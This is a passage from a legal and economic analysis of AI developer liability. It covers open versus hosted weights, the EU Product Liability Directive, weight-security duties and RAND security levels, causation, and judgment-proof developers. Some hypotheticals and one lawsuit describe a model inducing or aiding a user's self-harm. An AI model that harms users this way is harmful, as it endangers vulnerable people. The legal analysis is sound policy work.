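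Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, using a game between two companies. One builds a general-purpose model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other adapts the model to a particular use, and the two divide the revenue. Openness makes adapting the model cheaper, but the first company gives up usage fees and gets mainly a better reputation in return. Without regulation, companies with stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed, since they can sell access without much help.

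In the game, a regulator then sets a minimum level of openness and imposes a fixed cost on companies below it. The developer's best choice can be to meet that minimum exactly, so a threshold may produce models that are just open enough to qualify. Extra liability on hosted models would work like this fixed cost. In the worked example, a legal exemption worth more than 20 would make the developer publish, even without a difference in proof. The game leaves out harm to outsiders, so it can't show whether the added openness is worth having.

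If the models near the threshold are mostly weaker ones, a wrong choice does less damage. But the gap in ability isn't large. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites an October 2025 estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average.

The liability saving from publishing also grows with the size of the harm, while the difference in earnings may stay the same. If the possible harm in the example were ten times as large, publishing would save 300 in expected liability instead of 30. That could lead a developer to publish even if hosting would earn it much more, provided it could afford to pay the damages.

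### Where the law treats the two modes differently

So far the same rule has applied to hosting a model and publishing its weights, but existing law sometimes applies a stricter one to hosting. For example, products liability covers only those in the business of selling or distributing products. Ramakrishnan imagines a teenager who downloads a model that then induces him to harm himself, because the developer failed to test for such behavior. Products liability arguably applies if the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, perhaps to "commoditize the complement" (give away one product so that people will buy more of another). Without a commercial motive, the release almost certainly falls outside products liability, although the teenager could still sue for negligence.

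Courts could close this gap by applying products liability to every open release. But Ramakrishnan warns that, because products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model could be liable along with the company that trained it.

Strict liability for AI is most likely to encourage open release if it applies only to hosting. The common law's strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities might also be limited in this way, since courts are reluctant to apply it once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands. If the host in the example were strictly liable and the publisher liable only for negligence, hosting would net 210 and publishing 232, increasing the advantage of publishing from 10 to 22.

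European Union law contains a difference of this kind. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers and software as a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud, so the directive clearly covers hosted AI.

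Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to the recitals quoted in *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025). If a company later builds the exempt software into a commercial product, that company is liable for its defects. A patient harmed by a hospital product built on a free model could therefore sue the company that made the product. There would be no such company to sue if a stranger ran the free model at home.

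The exemption probably doesn't affect many developers near the threshold. A developer that earns $280 million from published weights would struggle to show that the release was noncommercial. The directive also treats software as commercial if the supplier collects personal data in return, with narrow exceptions. Universities, charities and hobbyists benefit most, and few of them would have hosted a model for millions of users.

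It is also unclear how the exemption applies to weights. The directive defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, whereas the AI Act's definition of an open model expressly mentions weights, according to a European Commission comparison. Many open-weight licenses also restrict use. According to Lawfare, a legal commentary site, the license for Meta's Llama 3.2 conflicted with the standard definition of open source because it barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model. A publisher might instead argue that bare weights are information, which the directive does not treat as a product, but no court has settled this.

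The directive's limits on damages matter more to the bank in the earlier examples. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the no-fault rule covers injury to people but not lost money. A bank robbed with the help of AI therefore couldn't use the rule to recover its losses, whether the developer published the model's weights or hosted the model.

The EU's AI Act also favors open models, though it is regulation and doesn't compensate victims. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but Qiu and colleagues note that the exemption doesn't apply if the developer makes money from them. Models classed as posing systemic risk, including the most capable ones, don't get the exemption either. The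 savings are therefore unlikely to decide how a company releases a frontier model.

For claims outside the directive, European victims depend on national rules, most of which require fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who favors a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over reviving such rules.

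### Does giving up control reduce a developer's duties?

A developer that hosts its model can make mistakes that it couldn't make if it only published the weights. Ramakrishnan thinks the law should leave room for a negligence claim when a user dies by suicide with the help of information from a model, and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. If the user had run published weights on his own laptop, the developer would have had nothing to monitor. A host must also pay to protect its weights from theft, which a publisher no longer needs to do.

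Nobel and colleagues describe how a publisher could use its lack of control over a model as a defense. It could argue that because it released the model "as is", the person who misused it is the proximate cause of the harm, meaning the cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. It could add that omitting safeguards was not careless, because nobody can build safeguards that users can't remove. They conclude that the most irreversible kind of open release may carry the least legal risk.

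These defenses are possible, but Nobel and colleagues cite no decision in which an AI developer won with them. A court could decide that giving up control was the careless act, much as Pennsylvania's highest court was prepared to condemn the release of a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The "as is" terms also offer weaker protection than they seem to, because they are part of a license between the developer and whoever downloads the model, and a stranger whose computer is hacked never agreed to them. Nobel and colleagues also mention the rule that tort law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, but that rule protects hosts as well.

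The EU directive also ties some duties to control. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, but it can be if it controlled the software updates that caused the defect or failed to supply updates needed for safety. This exception clearly covers a host. It may also cover a commercial publisher, because the directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, even if nobody installs them.

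### Choi's case against an open-source immunity

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that American tort law gives developers no blanket immunity for software they give away, though some may assume it does. He traces that assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, which he calls discredited. Ordinary tort law requires charities to take due care despite the good they do, and Choi sees no reason to treat donated AI differently.

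His longer 2025 article on open-source code examines the analogy with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive does not affect liability for tainted food. Legislatures have since given donors limited protection. A 1997 federal law likewise protects volunteers at nonprofits but not the nonprofits themselves.

Choi takes seriously the objection that liability would scare off unpaid volunteers, who write code that everyone uses but rarely have insurance. That objection hardly applies to a large company that publishes a model as part of its business strategy. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open-source AI to the same standards as closed systems and protect only genuine noncommercial research that meets strict conditions.

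Choi seems right that openness alone gives no immunity, but the worked example still holds because it already treats the publisher as fully liable in law. The publisher pays less there because victims can't prove their cases. Constitutional law could also favor publishers. Nobel and colleagues warn that courts might treat weights as protected speech, as some judges did with encryption code in the 1990s, and strike down rules that penalize publishing them.

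### Can victims prove causation without logs?

The victim of an attack with an open model has to show that the attacker used AI, which model it was, and that the attack wouldn't have happened without that model. The last point becomes harder to prove as more models appear online, because the developer can argue that the attacker would have used another one.

Under negligence, the victim must also link the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer failed to run a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have stopped the release or led to better safeguards. According to Weil, this is difficult with systems that nobody fully understands, and he takes it as a reason to prefer strict liability.

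Investigators can sometimes identify the open model behind a criminal tool. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. But knowing which model a tool was built on doesn't prove that a particular thief used the tool against a particular bank.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when requiring strict proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a Navy hospital negligently prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Little direct evidence linked the disease to the overdose, but Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence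 caused it.

This would help someone who knows which model was involved but can't prove that more testing would have prevented the harm. It wouldn't help someone who can't identify the model, because in *Zuchowicz* everybody knew who had prescribed the drug. The EU directive has a similar limit. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely, but the claimant still needs to sue the right company.

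*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) comes closer to the problem of open weights. Many companies had sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. California's highest court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

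Suppose developers publish three equally popular models, each with the 3% chance of causing 10,000 in harm, for a total expected harm of 900. If each developer pays a third of the damages whenever someone misuses any of the three, each expects to pay 300. That equals the expected harm from its own model, even though victims can't trace any attack to a particular model. Under this rule, the developer in the worked example would host its model. Logs would also become valuable, because a host could use them to show that the attacker hadn't used its model.

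AI models fit this rule less well than DES did, because the pills were practically identical, while models differ in ability and in how easily users can remove their safeguards. A download count is also a poor measure of a model's share of the harm. Suppose one of the three developers finds a way to cut its model's risk from 3% to 1%. Total expected harm falls by 200, but with fixed shares that developer saves only about 67, so it may not make the change. Courts could adjust the shares for risk if they had good evidence about each model. Several American states have rejected market-share liability even for DES.

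In practice, courts require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, where victims needn't prove carelessness, judges might require more proof of causation. He admits that this is speculative.

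If he is right, a reckless open release would be easier to connect to a harm than a careful one. The table does not include this advantage of negligence. In the strict liability example, the developer would go back to hosting if the proof rate in open cases rose from 20% to just 24%.

### Copies that stay in circulation

The example also treats each release as a one-time risk, but published weights can cause harm for years. Because a publisher can't recall old copies, it could still be held liable for them after it has stopped earning anything from the model.

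Suppose the host replaces its model after a year, while people keep using the published copies for a second year at a third of the original risk. Under strict liability, the second year raises the publisher's expected liability from 60 to 80. Publishing then nets 200, less than the 210 from hosting, so a developer that looked even two years ahead would host.

The later years may matter less in practice because attackers move on to newer models, some states bar product claims a fixed number of years after a sale, and managers under pressure to raise money this year may ignore lawsuits five years away. On the other hand, published weights preserve some evidence. A hosted model may have changed or disappeared by the time a case reaches trial, while an expert can still download the published one and show the jury what it does.

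## Could a duty to guard model weights encourage developers to publish them?

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or logs. Lawmakers have therefore begun to create weight-security duties, which require developers to protect unpublished weights from theft or leakage. A developer can end such a duty by publishing the weights, even though this gives would-be thieves the access the duty was meant to prevent.

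### What the current duties require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets no minimum level of security. Each company chooses its own practices and must then follow them. "Unreleased" seems to describe the weights rather than the model, so the clause probably covers hosted models as well as those still in development.

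New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. From January 2028, frameworks in Illinois must cover the security of weights. The state can fine violators, but the act gives victims no right to sue.

Publishing doesn't take a developer outside these laws. Under SB 53, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a large developer must first review the risks and its safeguards, and then publish a transparency report. But the act's definition of a critical safety incident is stricter about theft. Stealing a frontier model's weights counts as an incident if a single injury results, while deliberate misuse of published weights usually has to reach the act's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or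 more than $1 billion in property damage.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk, but the code explicitly ends that commitment once they publish the weights for download or securely delete them. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

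The second exemption removes part of the problem, because a developer whose model is weaker than the best open one has no security commitment to escape by publishing. The incentive to publish remains for developers with stronger models, whose publication would add the most risk. Signatories must also judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before releasing it. This should prevent the worst cases, but signatories set their own criteria for acceptability.

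### What it costs to keep weights secret

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). It defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop, and lists measures for reaching each level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
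|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
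| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, though it doesn't put a price on each level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If that was right, a duty to reach SL2 would have cost those labs almost nothing extra.

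RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. A law requiring it then would have left developers no lawful way to keep a model's weights private, while publishing them would have remained legal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that had to run a public chatbot under such limits could lose much of its business, in addition to what it spent on the buildings.

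Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, estimates that a national program of full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Much of that may be the ordinary cost of a data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center as $38 billion. Some security measures also seem to be getting less burdensome. SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even while a chip is processing it. NVIDIA, which sells such chips, measured a minimal loss of performance when running a language model this way.

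It is also hard to say how much security is enough. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Standards that a court or regulator could consult are only now appearing. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in May, and NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until September on its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

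### Who pays after a theft?

Products liability wouldn't help a person injured with stolen weights, because the developer never sold or distributed them, but negligence law might. Ramakrishnan imagines an employee who steals a poorly protected model and uses its dangerous capabilities to kill many people. The developer's general duty of reasonable care includes taking care not to enable someone else's crime.

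His closest authority is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in Florida in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax to his workplace, and his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory with lax security. Florida's highest court recognized that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, but did not decide whether the laboratory had breached it.

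Ramakrishnan also cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier version of the summary of American law that Shavell quotes. Under its rule, if someone's conduct is careless because of the risk of a crime, the crime itself is no defense. A developer that left its weights unguarded couldn't escape liability simply by blaming the thief.

Courts still sometimes decline, for reasons of policy or fairness, to hold one person liable for another's crime. Ramakrishnan finds that they often make no such exception when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. Whether model weights count as dangerous in this sense is unsettled. Anthrax, for example, has almost no everyday uses, while people may use the model that helps an attacker mostly for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. A car might be the better comparison, and American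 courts have long disagreed about whether a driver who leaves the keys inside is liable when a thief runs someone over.

The victim would also have to show that the developer's security was unreasonable. A company that kept its weights on an employee's laptop would probably lose, but one that had reached SL3 before a foreign intelligence agency stole them might well win. Victims may also find stolen weights as hard to trace as published ones.

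The duty of care extends to copies the developer sends elsewhere. Ramakrishnan quotes a Vox report that OpenAI representatives brought a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. A developer that handled such a delivery carelessly could be negligent even though it had sold nothing.

### When would a security duty change the release decision?

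In the earlier example, the developer earns $300 million by hosting its model and $280 million by publishing the weights. If there is no other liability, a security duty that adds more than $20 million to the cost of hosting makes publishing more profitable.

This can happen even if the required security is worth its price. Suppose theft accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 1% chance of serious misuse when the developer hosts the model, and spending 25 on security would eliminate that part of the risk. Serious misuse causes 10,000 of harm, so the security would reduce expected harm by 30. But hosting now nets 275, less than publishing would, so the developer publishes. Expected harm rises from 100 to 300, whereas hosting with the added security would have lowered it to 70.

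Liability for misuse makes a developer less likely to switch from hosting to publishing because of the duty. Under the negligence rule in the earlier table, hosting left the developer 50 better off than publishing, so the duty would have to cost more than 50 to make the developer publish. Under strict liability with perfect proof, it would have to cost more than 220.

For a company that makes most of its money from hosted access, the gap in earnings is far larger than 20. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI each had annualized revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue lost just a tenth of it by publishing its best model. Ignoring any savings on servers, the security duty would have to cost more than $3 billion a year for publishing to be more profitable.

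A developer also can't avoid all its security costs by publishing one model. It has to protect the weights while it trains and tests the model, and by the time it publishes, it is probably training the next one. The same guards, secure hardware and staff vetting protect all its models. The decision depends on how much it would save by publishing this particular model, which is likely to be much less than its security budget.

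The effect would therefore fall mainly on developers that earn little from secrecy. These are the same small labs and sellers of chips or cloud computing that liability is most likely to influence. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict security standards could keep smaller firms out of the market. A small lab might be able to rent space from a cloud provider that already meets the standard, which would cost less than building its own defenses.

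The state laws mostly exempt small developers. SB 53's framework requirement applies only to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer in the example would be exempt if the 300 were its only income. A large chip or cloud company that trained a frontier model would be covered, but it could comply by describing and following practices it chose itself. Compliance seems unlikely to cost enough to make anyone publish a model.

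### Trade secrets and careless publication

Most developers have good reasons to keep their weights secret whatever the law requires. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier weights as the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, which the developer may want to use again (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

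Developers that profit from keeping their weights secret probably won't publish them to save on security, but they may still spend too little on protecting them. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when an attacker compromises their systems, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A developer might value its secrets at a few hundred million dollars and protect them accordingly, even though a thief could use the model to do billions in damage. So there is still a case for a duty to guard weights, and it matters how lawmakers write it.

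Under common-law negligence, a developer can't easily escape a duty to guard model weights by publishing them. A laboratory with the duty recognized in *Stevens* couldn't satisfy it by leaving anthrax in a public park. Likewise, publishing a dangerous model without adequate reason may breach the developer's duty of care. The incentive to publish comes from narrower rules that cover only theft.

Even under a negligence rule, juries wouldn't treat lax security and publication alike in practice. They might well excuse publication because researchers and small companies benefit from open weights, but they have little reason to excuse lax security, since hardly anyone but the thief benefits from a theft.

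### Treating theft and publication alike

A statute could close the gap by applying the same liability to stolen and published weights. Arnold's (2023) *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, made for the Legal Priorities Project (now the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI), recommended that Congress consider holding developers strictly liable when someone maliciously uses either kind of weights, or creating a new legal duty instead. LawAI says the general aim is to make those best able to protect and compensate victims responsible for preventing malicious harm.

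Suppose the developer in the example also faces strict liability for harm from stolen or published weights, but victims can prove only 20% of cases of either kind, and the developer owes nothing for other misuse. Publishing then costs 60 in expected liability and nets 220. Hosting with the required security nets 275, so the developer hosts and protects the model.

With proof this poor, strict liability keeps the developer from publishing the weights, but the security duty is still needed to make the developer secure them. Without the duty, the host would expect to pay only 6 for thefts and wouldn't spend 25 to prevent them.

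Strict liability for both published and stolen models also prevents developers from evading liability through poor security. If it applied only to published models, and people harmed by a stolen model had to prove negligence, a developer that wanted its model in circulation might be tempted to guard it badly and hope for a leak. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one frontier model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled.

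The main objection is that this rule would burden useful open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasizes the value of open weights for reuse and adaptation, and most of that value goes to people who pay the developer nothing. In the example, publishing would be better for society than secure hosting if it brought outsiders more than 225 in extra benefits. A strictly liable publisher would still face the expected bill of 60 but receive none of those benefits to offset it. Atkinson thinks advocates of open models overstate their benefits, and disputes that they break up the dominance of a few large companies. Even if he is right about competition, a hospital that needs to keep its patient records on site is worse off if nobody publishes a good model.

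*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness instead of a choice between open and closed, and liability could be tiered too. Lawmakers could borrow the comparison in the EU code and apply the strict rule only to models more capable than any already available for download. That would spare most universities and hobbyists, whose models add little to what an attacker can already get. The rule would still apply to the developer of the most capable new open model, even though the benefits of publishing that model, like the dangers, are likely to be greatest.

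Regulators would have to decide which of two models is more capable when one is better at biology and the other at hacking. The cutoff would also move whenever anyone published a stronger model, so a developer could often avoid strict liability by waiting a few months. The wait could do some good if software companies used the time to fix flaws that the new model can find.

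## What happens when the damages exceed what the developer can pay?

Most examples so far assumed that the developer could pay whatever a court awarded. A large enough catastrophe would cost more than the company owns, and the victims would bear the rest. An injurer that can't pay the full award is judgment-proof, even if it could pay part of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this limit changes behavior. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

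### How limited assets reduce care

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of Shavell's model. An injurer spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. An accident causes harm *H*, and the injurer has assets *A*. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

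**x + p(x) × H**

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm only until its assets run out, so it minimizes

**x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A)**

If a developer's assets cover the harm it might cause, reducing the risk saves the developer as much as it saves society. If they don't, each reduction in risk saves the developer less than it saves society, so the developer takes too little care. Shavell proves that an injurer's care declines as its assets decline, and that an injurer with very few assets takes none.

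Under negligence, if due care costs *c*, the injurer takes it as long as

**c < the lowest possible value of x + p(x) × A**

The right-hand side is the least the injurer could expect to pay if it fell short of the standard and risked its assets. As in the earlier filter example, the injurer gains more from taking care under negligence than under strict liability, because meeting the standard removes its liability altogether. It therefore still meets the standard when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. If its assets are small enough, it ignores the standard and takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

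Shavell adds that judgment-proof injurers also take up risky activities too often. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

Legal costs make the problem worse for the smallest companies. Miceli and Segerson point out that victims won't sue if the injurer's assets wouldn't cover both sides' costs. If a trial would cost each side $3 million, a startup with $5 million could expect not to be sued and would have no financial reason to take care under either rule.

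### A $200 billion catastrophe

Insolvency is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can buy a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety program.

| Safety program | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected damages, if it could pay in full ($ million) | Cost plus expected damages, with $5 billion in assets ($ million) |
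|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

A strictly liable developer that could pay all damages in full would choose the comprehensive program, at a total expected cost of $400 million. A developer with only $5 billion to lose would choose the basic program, at an expected cost to itself of $60 million. Expected harm would then be $2 billion instead of $200 million.

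Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on which program the court requires. If the advanced program counts as reasonable care, the developer buys it for $50 million and owes no damages, which is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic program. If the court requires the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million, the developer would rather buy the basic program and risk bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability.

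By Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence can't give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. He says it does so for both of the stricter programs, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. But the comprehensive program costs $200 million even if courts always excuse a developer that buys it, while a developer with no program would expect to lose only $100 million. A court applying Judge Hand's test should still require the comprehensive program, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

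His claim holds for the advanced program if courts are fairly predictable. If they always find fault with the basic program, they must excuse developers with the advanced program more than 60% of the time for his claim to hold. Juries may not excuse them that often after a $200 billion catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan proposes letting victims of an obvious malfunction reach a jury without further evidence of breach, which would make developers even less likely to be excused. He argues that developers would still have some incentive to take care because they'd have a small but meaningful chance of persuading the jury that they did, but in his own example a small chance doesn't give them enough incentive.

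The same figures show what developers of other sizes would do.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced program required | Negligence, comprehensive program required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | None | None | None |
| $1–4 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $4–8 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $8–30 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $30–37.5 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
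| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Negligence leads to more care than strict liability in only two of these ranges, and which of the two depends on the standard courts set. If courts require only the advanced program, strict liability leads to more care from the wealthiest developers, because under negligence they have no reason to do more than the court requires. The ranges would change with other figures, but a court that doesn't know a developer's finances can't easily choose the standard that would lead that developer to take the most care.

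Limited assets also make strict liability less effective at discouraging releases that aren't worth their risk. Under strict liability, the $5 billion developer buys the basic program and releases the model if it expects to earn more than $60 million, even though the release costs society about $2 billion in safety spending and expected harm. Under negligence with the advanced program as the standard, it releases the model if it expects to earn more than $50 million. Strict liability would therefore prevent few releases that negligence allows, only those expected to earn between $50 million and $60 million.

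Economists disagree about how often negligence has the advantage. Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention, that doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But most AI safety work costs money, and victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on safety. Miceli and Segerson find that a strictly liable injurer may then spend more on care than is best for society, although negligence still produces the right level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) dispute the view that insolvency is generally less of a problem under negligence.

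The cost of care makes little difference for rare catastrophes. It works like a discount on safety spending equal to the chance of an accident, so the developer in the example would save at most two cents on each dollar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) also gives little weight to the effect for unlikely disasters. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

### Larger disasters at no extra cost to the developer

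The safety programs change the chance of a catastrophe but not how much damage it would do. Limited assets distort a developer's choices even more when those choices affect the amount of damage.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a powerful model in two ways. The safer way might be hosted access, and the more dangerous one an open-weight release. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion in property damage under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more dangerous one. The more dangerous release is also much more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

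Suppose a developer with $500 billion is choosing between two releases. Expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, but the developer expects to pay $5 billion in damages in either case. It would therefore accept $40 billion of additional expected harm to others for any increase in its own profit.

A negligence rule can give the developer a reason to choose the safer release. If that choice made it 10 percentage points more likely to convince a jury that it had been careful, the choice would be worth $500 million to the developer. Ramakrishnan is right that even a modest improvement in the odds matters when the stakes are this high, but $500 million is small compared with the difference in expected harm between the two releases. A developer that could earn $1 billion more from the dangerous release would still choose it.

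Ramakrishnan also argues that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practices offers some protection from insolvency. He says they couldn't make that argument under strict liability. They could still point out that good safeguards make a disaster less likely, but they would have no financial argument for limiting the damage from a disaster that would ruin the company anyway.

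Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that developers have too little incentive to prevent harms so large that courts couldn't enforce full compensation. He proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, but concedes that this won't work for risks that don't cause such accidents first.

### Gambling for resurrection

So far we have assumed that the developer is solvent until a disaster occurs. Its incentives may get worse once it faces a judgment it already knows it can't pay.

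Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to lose a lawsuit for $8 billion. If it runs its business cautiously, it earns another $1 billion before the judgment. The victims collect all $6 billion, and the shareholders get nothing. If it instead rushes out a new model with little testing, it has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing $3 billion. If the model succeeds, the company has $15 billion, pays the victims in full and keeps $7 billion. If the model fails, the victims divide the remaining $2 billion.

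Rushing raises the shareholders' expected payoff from nothing to $1.4 billion. It cuts the victims' expected compensation from $6 billion to $3.2 billion, so they lose twice as much as the shareholders gain. Economists who study failing banks call this gambling for resurrection. The rushed model might also injure new people, but their possible lawsuits would do little to deter shareholders who will lose everything unless the model succeeds.

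Bankruptcy law limits these gambles. After an American company files for bankruptcy, it needs a judge's approval for transactions outside its ordinary business, and creditors can ask the judge to replace its managers. The danger is greater while a lawsuit is pending, and lawsuits can last for years.

A company may also take risks because it fears its competitors. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to the company's survival, it may take more care than is best for society. But it takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts if the main threat is weak profits, because each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely.

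Trout thinks AI startups mostly fear falling behind, so their wish to survive makes them neglect rare catastrophes. He cites as evidence of neglect reports of rushed safety evaluations and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. But a healthy company that expected to profit from speed could also do these things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives more direct evidence of the fear. He reads Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI.

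Studies of other industries that Trout cites found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These companies may have been unable to afford more safety, so the studies are weak evidence that they gambled deliberately.

### What else could the developer lose?

Shareholders normally don't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts, but its founders and directors can lose their jobs, their shares and their control of the technology. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He concludes that other pressures, including the race for market share, matter more than limited assets. This is a guess about two people, but it is a good reason not to treat the model's predictions as forecasts. Executives may also fear prison, and Shavell notes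 that criminal penalties can deter people when the risk of losing their assets is not enough.

Lawsuits can also deter companies by harming their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found this harm deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. He thinks negligence suits can cause more of it, because plaintiffs have to investigate how the company behaved. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged in its suit that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

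A good reputation gives a developer more to lose, but only a limited amount. If a $1 trillion disaster would destroy the developer's business, its reputation gives it no more reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

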